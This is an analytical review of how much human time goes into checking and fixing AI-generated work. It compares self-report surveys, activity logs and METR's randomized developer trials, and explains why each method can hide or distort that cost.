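# The Hidden Cost of Checking AI-Generated Work: Self-Reports, Activity Logs and Controlled Trials

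## What counts as checking AI work, and how can its cost stay hidden?

Generative AI systems produce code, business reports, clinical notes and teaching material, often within minutes. The people who ask for this work usually remain responsible for it, and AI mistakes can look just like correct work, so someone has to check the output. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is right and fit for use by reading it, testing it or looking up the sources behind it. Rework means correcting the output, giving the AI a new instruction or doing the job again after checking finds a problem.

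Both take human time. An employer who wants to know whether an AI tool saves hours has to count the hours people spend checking its output. Anyone who wants humans to oversee AI work in large volumes needs the same count, because oversight is practical only if careful checking doesn't take too long. Unfortunately, checking is hard to observe. Much of it is silent reading, people do it in short stretches between other tasks, and sometimes they skip it.

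### Two analysts and one draft

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' financial filings. The job takes 90 minutes by hand. A careful analyst checks the AI's draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. A quick analyst reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes.

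From the start of the task to the handover, the careful analyst takes 34 minutes and the quick analyst takes 6. Measured this way against the 90-minute baseline, the careful analyst saves 56 minutes (62%) and the quick analyst saves 84 minutes (93%), which is 28 minutes more.

The recorded time doesn't show that the quick analyst's brief still contains two wrong figures. An error that is still in the work at handover is an escaped defect, and it causes trouble later, when a reader notices it or, worse, relies on it. In Lijo's account, the quick analyst has only postponed 28 minutes of work. If other people need more than 28 minutes in total to notice the two figures, trace them and correct whatever now depends on them, the quick route took longer overall. That is 14 minutes per figure, which isn't much for a reader who does not have the filings open.

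A single total also doesn't show how either analyst spent the time. The careful analyst's extra 28 minutes cover two different activities, comparing the draft with the filings and fixing it. The quick analyst also did some checking by reading the draft through, which will expose a garbled sentence but seldom a plausible number from the wrong quarter.

### Where checking begins and ends

An AI-assisted task has five stages. The person specifies the work, waits while the AI produces it, checks the result, fixes any mistakes and hands the result over. Even when the draft has no mistakes, the person still spends time on the first three stages, because they cannot know the draft is correct until they check it.

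In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks largely on their own. The researchers then had each developer draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent, and arrived at seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Teach means sending the agent a correction, and Manual Fix means making the correction oneself. Both are rework and lead back to Review, so every correction has to be checked again. Update Assets means writing lessons into files that the agent will use on later tasks.

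These developers clearly distinguished Monitor, when they followed the agent's reasoning and file changes as they appeared, from Wait, when they turned to something else (one watched YouTube). Monitoring is checking done while the agent is still working, and it seems to be common. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed its changes or explanations after 75% of its responses. A researcher who counts all the time before the agent finishes as "waiting" therefore misses a real part of the checking.

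Confusing checking with rework can also hide the effort of checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They reported no significant time savings because their clinical responsibility required them to verify all of it. Ratings from three people are weak measurements, but they show how someone who counted only edits could conclude that the drafts needed almost no human effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts the effort of redoing a task separately from the effort of checking it. It also distinguishes between depths of checking, since finding obvious errors takes less effort than recomputing a result or consulting an expert. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), checking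 a scientific argument can include recovering unstated assumptions and testing whether the evidence supports the claims.

The measured share of time spent checking AI work can more than double within the same sessions, depending on which activities count as checking. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete short tasks with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The programmers then watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of session time, and verifying plus editing them took 34.3%. All the activities specific to Copilot, which also include writing prompts, waiting, and accepting code with the intention of checking it later, took 51.5%. Even this largest figure excludes debugging and testing, although the code under test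 may well have come from Copilot. The percentages are dated because the study used the August 2022 version of the tool.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) categorises the work differently. The study, a trial by the research organisation METR, includes screen recordings with separate labels for reading the AI's output, cleaning up AI code and running tests. It reports that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output. That figure is a poor measure of checking because it includes cleaning, which is rework, and leaves out running tests. Comparing it with the 22.4% from Copilot users therefore doesn't show that checking came to take a smaller share of developers' time.

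The categories in these studies match the five stages only roughly:

| Stage | Park and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Plan | Crafting a prompt | Writing a prompt |
| Waiting | Wait | Waiting for a suggestion | Waiting on generation |
| Checking | Monitor, Review | Verifying a suggestion; debugging and testing | Reading the output; running tests; checking by hand |
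| Rework | Teach, Manual Fix | Editing the last suggestion | Cleaning AI code |
| Handing over | No separate stage | No separate activity | Submitting the code for review |

Even when time is broken down by stage, the stages can overlap. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) reports averages of 11.73 minutes for reviewing the assistant's responses and 7.51 minutes for prompting it. But participants also prompted the assistant to run or test code, so some of their checking was probably counted as prompting.

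### Reported, actual and required checking time

Reported checking time is how long people say they spend checking, in a survey, an interview or a diary. Actual checking time is how long they do spend, as measured by recordings, logs or direct timing. Required checking time is how long they would need to reduce escaped defects to a stated level. Suppose the quick analyst, whose whole task took six minutes, later tells an interviewer that checking the brief took ten. The reported time is then longer than the actual time, and the actual time is shorter than the time needed to catch the wrong figures.

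The time required for checking depends on the stakes. A brief for a board needs more checking than notes for a colleague, even if the two contain the same numbers. Timing a check doesn't show how much time it required. The careful analyst found two errors, but the 34 minutes don't show whether a third remained.

Researchers have three main instruments for studying the other two quantities and the time that AI saves.

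Self-reports can capture work that leaves no electronic trace, such as thinking or reading on paper, but they depend on memory and on how the question is worded. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, compared Americans' answers about working hours with time diaries from the same group. People overestimated their hours when asked how much they usually worked, but not when asked how much they had actually worked.

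Activity logs, also known as telemetry, are records that software makes automatically: keystrokes, acceptances, approvals, time stamps. Memory does not distort them, but they record only events, and most checking happens between events. Whoever analyses a log must therefore decide how long a silent gap can last and still count as work. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, note that researchers have set this cut-off anywhere from five minutes to an hour. If a person reads filings for 25 minutes without touching the keyboard, a one-hour cut-off counts all 25 minutes as work and a five-minute cut-off counts none. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) counts only those ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message to the AI. That rule would leave out ten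 or twenty minutes of the same silent reading, and would count a full ten minutes for a window containing one short message.

Controlled trials randomly assign tasks or people to work with or without AI, then compare the average times. Of these methods, only trials directly measure how long such work takes without AI. The measured time includes checking that people forget and software misses, as long as it happens before timing stops. A trial alone does not show which activity used the time, or how long any particular task would have taken under the other condition. It also does not count errors that surface after handover, unless the researchers inspect the finished work.

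### Wrong minutes and wrong comparisons

People can misreport the minutes they spent. Even if they remember those minutes accurately, they can misjudge how much time AI saved them, because they must also estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

The perception gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the saving people believe they got and the saving they actually got. Suppose the careful analyst correctly reports spending 34 minutes on the brief but believes it would have taken three hours by hand, when it would have taken 90 minutes. The analyst claims a saving of 81%, but the true saving is 62%, so the gap is 19 points. If the analyst instead knows the job takes 90 minutes by hand but remembers the 34 minutes as 20, the claimed saving is 78% and the gap is about 16 points. Someone who sees only the gap can't tell which error produced it.

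People can overreport or underreport the time they spend working. Hart and colleagues recorded the keystrokes of 33 programming students and found that the students reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour they had worked. In *Assessing Physicians’ Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, physicians recalled working 57.3 hours in the previous week, while an app had recorded 65.6. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (2021) compared logged with self-reported use of digital media and raised concerns about any finding that rests on self-reports alone. None of these studies examined the checking of AI output, but they do mean that nobody should assume in advance that people underreport the time they spend on it.

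Errors in judging how much time AI saves look more one-sided so far, with people tending to overestimate the savings. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected simple tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI, but needed 86.2. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with AI note-taking tools. Of these physicians, 86.5% felt that their documentation time had fallen, but that feeling had no overall link to the measured change. The METR trial shows most plainly that people can record their time and still misjudge the savings. The minutes its developers reported for each task showed that AI had lengthened the work by 19%, but they believed it had shortened the work by 20%.

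### Four ways the cost stays hidden

People forget how much time they spend checking, partly because checking rarely has a start and an end that anyone would note down. Memory for working time also fades quickly. In the mobile-app study, physicians could not give precise hours for 16% of the days in the previous week and 39% of the days in the week before that.

Software logs can miss the time people spend checking AI work. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, used Claude to estimate time savings from 100,000 conversations. It puts the average saving at about 80% but states that the method cannot account for time people spend validating the output outside the conversation. Logs can also stop too early, because programmers often accept a suggestion first and read it afterwards (deferred checking). For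 suggestions accepted this way, Mozannar and colleagues measured an average of 3.25 seconds of verification before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds once they included the later reading.

Displaced checking is checking done by someone other than the person who used the AI, and a question about one's own time will miss it. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), respondents stated how many hours their own tool had saved or added, so the figure left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Checking time also grows with the number of readers, because each one who wants to verify a document has to reconstruct its reasoning. If the quick analyst's brief goes to six people and each spends five minutes puzzling over an odd figure, they spend 30 minutes in total, more than the analyst's 28-minute advantage. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated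 university course material, warns that checking can disappear into the unrecorded hours of insecurely employed graduate teachers, and recommends that course teams log the time so that they can see whether checking declines.

Sometimes nobody checks the work at all. The skipped minutes then look like a real saving in every record, and even a perfectly accurate self-report or activity log would show that the quick analyst took six minutes. Lijo's mathematical model of checking predicts this pattern for people who trust an AI too much, with less time spent and more errors in the finished work. To discover the missing effort, somebody has to compare the figures in the finished brief with the filings.

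## How much checking do people say they do?

In two large surveys published in 2026, office workers who use AI said they spend about two to four hours a week checking its output. Other surveys asked about fixing the output, or about checking and fixing combined, and their results range from roughly one hour a week to more than thirty. All of these figures are based on people's own estimates, and most come from companies that sell software meant to reduce that work.

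### Hours of checking and hours of fixing

The four-hour figure comes from Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026). Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 desk-based employees and 400 senior executives in the United States and the United Kingdom for Foxit, which makes PDF software. The executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and said they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. The other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on validation.

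The executives gained 16 minutes a week (276 − 260), and the other users lost 14 (230 − 216). Even so, 89% of the executives and 79% of the other users said they felt more productive.

Those 16- and 14-minute figures are unreliable because each is a small difference between two large estimates. If the executives overstated their validation time by 26 minutes, a tenth of the total, their real gain was 42 minutes. Rounding alone could put their gain anywhere from 8 to 24 minutes, because a saving of 4.6 hours could mean 273 to 279 minutes and Foxit appears to have rounded the validation times to the nearest ten minutes.

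The two-hour figure comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Glean, which sells an AI platform to companies. It covers 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours on "botsitting", the researchers' term for the work of making AI usable.

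Only about a third of those 6.4 hours went to checking. Workers spent 2.2 hours supervising outputs, which means reviewing them for errors. They spent 2.3 hours giving the AI context, which is part of specifying the task, and 1.7 hours on debugging, a form of rework that mostly involved changing the prompt or the model until the output was usable. Cleaning up and switching between tools took the remaining 0.2 hours. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes all six hours as checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, which omits the time spent giving context, the largest item.

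Press accounts have stretched a figure from Workday, a maker of human-resources software, even further. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for Workday in November 2025, half of them leaders and half employees, all at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Workday calculated that rework took up about 37% of the time AI saved. Workday's press release (2026) counted "double-checking outputs" as part of that rework, and Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026) also included "verifying output".

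According to the methodology on the last page of Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, respondents estimated only how long they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". So the 37% compares the time people saved by using AI themselves with the time they spent repairing other people's AI output. That comparison can make sense for a whole company, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spends checking their own AI output. The figure is also coarse because Workday used the midpoints of ranges, so an answer of "one to three hours", for example, would count as two.

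Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at large companies about the time they spend revising and redoing AI output. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), 58% spent at least three hours a week on this and 35% spent five or more. Since so many spent more than 4.5 hours, that figure must be an average, although the headline's "up to" presents it as a maximum.

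The highest numbers come from finance. Sage, which sells accounting software, found that 48% of finance professionals spend 15 or more hours a week on verification and 19% spend more than 30, according to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*. Sage lists validation, debugging, recovering explanations, testing whether results repeat, handling exceptions, tracing and governance review as overhead that AI adds. Finance staff already checked figures as part of their jobs before AI arrived, so some of them probably counted work they would have done anyway.

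### The answers as a share of a working week

The table converts each answer to a share of a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes). For Workday, it uses the 1.5 weeks a year that the company says highly engaged employees lose to fixing AI output.

| Survey | Activity | Arithmetic | Share of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit, executives | Validating | 260 ÷ 2,400 minutes | 10.8% |
| Foxit, other users | Validating | 230 ÷ 2,400 minutes | 9.6% |
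| Hinds and colleagues | Supervising outputs | 2.2 ÷ 40 hours | 5.5% |
| Hinds and colleagues | All "botsitting" | 6.4 ÷ 40 hours | 16.0% |
| Zapier, in Tech Newsday | Revising and redoing | 4.5 ÷ 40 hours | 11.3% |
| Workday | Fixing output from others | 1.5 ÷ 52 weeks | 2.9% |
| Sage, in Accounting Today | Verification, top 48% | at least 15 ÷ 40 hours | at least 37.5% |
| Sage, in Accounting Today | Verification, top 19% | more than 30 ÷ 40 hours | more than 75% |

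For checking alone, the reported figures range from 5.5% in Glean's study to 10.8% in Foxit's, even though Foxit's covered only document work and Glean's covered AI work of every kind. I would expect the narrower subject to produce the smaller number, so differences in wording or in the samples probably explain much of the gap.

The surveys differ more when checking time is measured as a share of the time people say AI saves them. Checking takes up 106% of the claimed savings for Foxit's ordinary users (230 ÷ 216 minutes) and 20% for Glean's respondents (2.2 ÷ 11 hours). Most of this gap comes from the difference in claimed savings. Glean's 11 hours may not be a direct estimate of time saved, because its respondents also said AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours.

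The title of Cawley's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (2026), an October article in TechRadar, implies a much heavier burden than any average in the table. Taken literally, it means that workers spend more than 20 hours of a 40-hour week correcting AI output, over four times Zapier's average. Such a claim is more plausible if it covers only the time people spend with AI. Glean's respondents spent 37% of that time on botsitting and 36% using AI to produce work. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), nearly half of respondents said they spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, but this includes writing instructions as well as checking.

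The denominator can also change within a single article. *Survey* (Mousicos, 2026), published on the business site Tech.co, reports that small and medium-sized firms spend 26% of the time they use AI reworking its output, including editing and fact-checking, but the headline gives the figure as 26% of the time AI saves. For someone who uses AI for ten hours a week and saves four, the first version means 2.6 hours of reworking and the second about one.

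### How often developers say they check code

A natural time for software developers to check code is just before they commit it, or record the change in the project's shared history. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar asked 1,149 developers in October 2025 whether they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Of these, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed.

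About half of developers in the survey say they always check AI code before committing it, and another quarter claim something close to that. ITPro reported that fewer than half say they review it, but that leaves out developers who usually check. Someone who checks nine changes out of ten can't completely agree with "always", and would probably choose "somewhat agree". Even so, the survey figures may be too high, since few professionals like to admit that they commit code unread. The survey statement also covers any check, from a glance to a full set of tests.

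Sonar also asked developers how much effort they put into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. About 95% reported at least some effort, and 59% called it moderate or substantial. These answers combine checking with rework and can't be converted into hours.

Developers in the survey report spending an average of 24% of their working week, or 9.6 hours, on "toil", meaning tasks that frustrate them or hold them back. This share hardly differs between frequent and infrequent AI users. Toil includes dealing with old technical debt and badly documented code, so the 9.6 hours are not a measure of checking time. The sources of toil do vary with AI use. Among developers who use AI several times a day, 25% named correcting or rewriting AI code as one of their biggest sources of toil, compared with 15% of those who use it weekly or occasionally.

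### Why subtracting one answer from another can mislead

Foxit's net figures are correct only if people reported their savings before subtracting the time they spent validating, which they may not have done. The careful analyst in Lijo's example needs 90 minutes by hand and 34 with AI, including 28 minutes of checking and fixing. Asked how much time AI saved, the analyst could reasonably answer 84 minutes, thinking only of the drafting, or 56 minutes, thinking of the whole job. Subtracting 28 from 84 gives the true saving of 56 minutes, but subtracting it from 56 counts the checking twice and gives only 28.

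If Foxit's executives had already accounted for checking when they estimated the time they saved, they gained 4.6 hours a week, not 16 minutes. On the same reading, the other users gained 3.6 hours instead of losing time. This uncertainty is far larger than the rounding error, and it also applies to subtracting Glean's 6.4 hours from its 11.

A better survey question can avoid the need to subtract checking time from reported savings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many additional hours workers who had used AI in the past week thought they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. A careful answer already accounts for time spent checking, although people still have to imagine a week without AI, which is hard.

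Another difficulty is that human work needs checking too. A manager who spends three hours a week reading AI-drafted reports might previously have spent two hours reading reports written by staff, so AI would have added only one hour. None of the hourly figures in the table subtracts the time people would have spent checking human work. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it takes less. Going by those answers, much of the time developers spend reviewing AI code replaces time they would have spent reviewing human code.

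Workday's report is inconsistent about how rigorously people check AI output compared with human work. On one page, 77% of the group most burdened by rework check AI output "with more rigor than human work". Two pages later, the 77% are daily AI users who apply "the same or more rigor", which includes people who check AI output just as they check human work.

### Who answers, and who is selling

Averages can also mislead because a few heavy users account for much of the total. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. The 9% of workers who said AI saves them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If checking is as concentrated as the savings, few people spend close to an average of two or four hours on it.

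Executives also report saving more time than other employees do. The consulting firm Section surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers, and Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* reports that two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them zero to two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight. Executives in Foxit's survey likewise claimed larger savings than other users, and 60% of them were highly confident in AI output, compared with a third of the others.

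Glean's average saving of 11 hours looks very high next to these figures and the Census Bureau's. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards heavy AI users, senior staff and technology companies, though they say their main findings hold after adjusting for such differences. Heavy users probably also have more output to check, so Glean's 2.2 hours shouldn't be generalized to the whole workforce.

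The vendors have an interest in the results. Foxit's head of marketing uses the survey in TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity* to argue for document tools that make output easier to validate. The headline of Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) attributes lost gains to a lack of context, and Glean sells software that supplies AI with company context. Sonar sells code-checking software and reports that its customers are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code.

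A commercial interest doesn't make the survey answers false, and most of Glean's named authors work at universities. The interest shows more in the choice of categories and headlines. Glean led with 6.4 hours of botsitting rather than 2.2 hours of supervising. The Census Bureau and Northeastern University, where Lazer and colleagues ran their survey, have no such product to sell, but their headline results are about time saved, not time spent checking.

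### What surveys are good for

Surveys can cover a wider range of work than any single experiment or software log. The Census Bureau asked about 11 tasks, including searching for technical help, writing and coding. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which people who often use AI at work reported shorter searches and quicker writing, but most said the job takes as much mental effort as before. Large samples also allow comparisons between industries. In Glean's survey, 39% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, but the figure was 28% in professional services and 42% in construction. These comparisons are more reliable than the hourly totals because everyone answered the same question, although people in some industries may be more willing to admit to skipping a check.

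Surveys can also capture checking that no software records, such as phoning a colleague about a number, but only if people noticed they were doing it. Paul Leonardi, one of Glean's co-authors, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools. If Leonardi is right, the 6.4 hours may be too low, since workers estimated them themselves.

Repeated surveys are more reliable, because a consistent error distorts a trend less than a total. If people always overstate their checking by half, a real rise from two hours to three will appear as a rise from three to four and a half, also an increase of 50%. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* tracks trends with a quarterly, nationally representative survey, and finds that more American workers are using generative AI, using it more often and saving more time. Hinds and colleagues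 also plan to track their own measures over time, which could show whether reported checking is rising. Comparisons over time will work only if people's errors stay about the same size as they get used to the tools.

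## What happened when developers' estimates were set against the clock?

Measuring the error in people's estimates requires both asking for an estimate and timing the same work. Becker and colleagues did both in METR's early-2025 trial. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure.

### The trial

METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

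Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger jobs into pieces of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw, usually a simulated coin flip, then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were defined before the draw, developers couldn't save the easy ones for AI, and longer code couldn't make AI look more productive.

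Developers could use AI on 136 randomly chosen tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are far behind today's, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast developers work with AI now. It is more useful as a test of whether people can tell how fast they are working.

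For each task, developers logged their active minutes before submitting the code for another developer to review, then any minutes they spent on changes the reviewer asked for. The completion time is the sum of the two, which includes the developer's own reading and testing but not the reviewer's time.

Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The times they logged, however, were 19% longer when AI was allowed.

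### From minutes to a perception gap

The 24% forecast compares total hours. Multiplying the average forecasts by the 246 tasks gives about 457 hours without AI and about 348 hours with it, which is 24% less.

The 19% comes from a regression, a method that fits an equation to the data:

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Some tasks are bigger than others, so the equation includes the forecast to compare tasks that the developers had expected to take about equally long. The estimate of b was about 0.17, and raising e to that power gives 1.19, or 19% more time. The 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how much chance could have shifted the result, ran from 2% to 39% more time.

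The 20% comes from the exit survey, which asked each developer by what factor AI had changed their speed. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant half as fast, and 1 meant no change. An answer of 1.25 means the work took 1/1.25, or 80%, of the time it would have taken without AI. METR averaged the implied times, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks.

The developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but measured times were 19% longer with AI, a gap of 39 percentage points. For example, if a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, a developer who knows it took 119 minutes and believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand (119 ÷ 0.8).

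The evidence for a gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. At the low end of METR's interval, where AI added only 2% to task time, the estimates would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points. If AI had made no difference, they would have been wrong by 20.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, although they overestimated the savings overall. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

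Developers don't always overestimate the gain from AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes an earlier trial in which freelance developers used GitHub Copilot on a small, self-contained programming task. They estimated a gain of about 35%. The measured gain was 56%, but its confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right.

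### 19%, 24% or 34%

Lijo recalculated the result using the data METR published for each task. The 246 tasks produce several headline figures, depending on the averaging method and whether the analyst adjusts for difficulty.

METR's regression averages the effect of AI on a log scale, which describes the change for a typical task. An employer adding up hours wants the change in total time, which can differ. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. On a log scale, the halving and doubling cancel, so the average change is zero, but the total time rises 25%, from 120 minutes to 150.

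| Average | Adjusted for forecast difficulty | Not adjusted | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task (log scale) | 19% slower | 23% slower | 39 or 43 points |
| Total hours | 24% slower | 34% slower | 44 or 54 points |

The two rows differ mainly because the times were more spread out when AI was allowed, as in the example. Lijo found little sign that AI did relatively worse on long tasks. The two columns differ because random assignment happened to give the AI group harder tasks. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues reported the 34% in a footnote and explained why they preferred the adjusted figure.

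The adjusted figures are better because the effects of an unlucky draw should not be attributed to AI. Whether 19% or 24% is the right figure depends on what it is for, but the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect either way.

Lijo also recalculated the confidence interval with a method designed for small numbers of participants, and got −0.2% to 41.6%. That just includes zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is weaker than METR's interval suggests. The effect on individual tasks is even less certain, because each task was done only once, either with AI or without. AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

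It is even less certain that a new trial would find a slowdown. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that results vary between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

### The logged minutes held up

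One objection is that the 19% also rests on self-reports, because the developers logged their own times. If people can't reliably say how much time AI saved them, they may not reliably report how long a task took either.

Becker and colleagues checked the logged times against the screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the logged times gave a slowdown of 24%, and the lengths of the recordings gave 25%. This 24% is higher than the main result because it covers only some of the tasks, and it is unrelated to the 24% in the table. So the slowdown did not come from developers logging too many minutes on AI tasks.

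Because the check compares percentages, it would miss an error that affected both kinds of task by the same proportion. If all the developers had overstated all their times by a tenth, the measured slowdown would have been the same. Such an error wouldn't affect the perception gap, but it would distort any count of total hours taken from the logs.

The developers also had advantages that survey respondents lack. They knew in advance that they had to track active time, wrote down a figure for each task, and usually had a recording running. The programming students in Hart and colleagues' study were much less accurate.

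The question about time saved was much harder. Developers had to give a single estimate for all their tasks, about 15 on average, and METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. By then, developers may have misremembered how long the tasks took, misjudged how long they would have taken without AI, or both. The logs can't show which, but the experiments on time judgment described next can.

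The trial shows that a person who notes the minutes spent on each task can produce usable data, which is encouraging for surveys of checking time. But the office workers who told Foxit they spent nearly four hours a week on validation gave an overall estimate, which is more like the developers' exit survey than their logs.

### Nine percent of the time and every line of the code

The recordings also show how the developers spent their time. Paid labellers watched 143 hours of video and sorted it into 27 activities, at a resolution of about ten seconds. METR then removed recordings with technical faults, tasks where the developer had broken the rules, and tasks whose logged time differed from the recording by more than 20%. That left 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed.

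The 9% figure for time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output comes from those 44 tasks. Yet in the exit survey, 75% of developers said they typically read every line of the AI code they used. Nine percent sounds like too little time for that much reading, which could suggest that they exaggerated.

The 74 recordings average 68 minutes, and 9% of that is about six minutes, enough to read 72 lines at five seconds a line. That could easily cover "every line" of AI code in a small bug fix, but it may not in a change that contains more.

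The survey figure covers only AI code that developers included in their work, while the 9% also covers output they looked at and threw away. This was common, since those using METR's Cursor subscriptions accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the code and doing it by hand.

On the other hand, the 9% leaves out all testing, including trying the code by hand and stepping through it with a debugger, and it may miss some of the reading too. Labellers could see the screen but not what the developer was looking at, so they might have labelled time spent reading the AI's code as "reading code" if the developer accepted it and read it later among other files, or as "thinking" if the developer stopped and stared at it.

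Some of the rework is probably missing as well. The label for cleaning AI code lists changes to spacing and minor reorganisation, but 56% of developers said in the exit survey that they usually made major changes to AI code. A labeller could reasonably have counted those changes as writing code. Prompting and waiting also had separate labels, and waiting took about 4% of the time.

So it's impossible to tell from the 9% figure whether the 75% were exaggerating. Finding out would require counting the lines of AI code in each finished change and comparing that count with the time spent reading.

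The selection of tasks is another problem, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers didn't record small fixes after a review. Developers also used no AI in 16.4% of the recordings where it was allowed. If METR's average includes those recordings, the share on tasks that used AI would be nearer 11% (9 ÷ 0.836).

Even so, judging by the recordings, visible checking alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, removing the 9% spent on visible checking still leaves 108 minutes, and removing the 4% spent waiting as well leaves about 104. The remaining slowdown must come from activities such as prompting, testing and idle time, which together took more time than the developers saved on coding and looking things up.

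Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was the AI's unreliability, which forces people to check and redo its work. Three others were the size of the projects, the developers' expertise and the unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. The fifth was overoptimism, because developers who think AI is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't. The researchers warn against relying on any one of these findings, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

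### The second trial

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) announced that the data were unreliable and that the method would change.

Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and *METR's developer productivity research (2026)* criticizes people for nonetheless quoting the 18% as a proven productivity boost. The estimate also depends on which average is used. Lijo puts the saving for returning developers at 25% when it is calculated by total hours.

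The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person 20.

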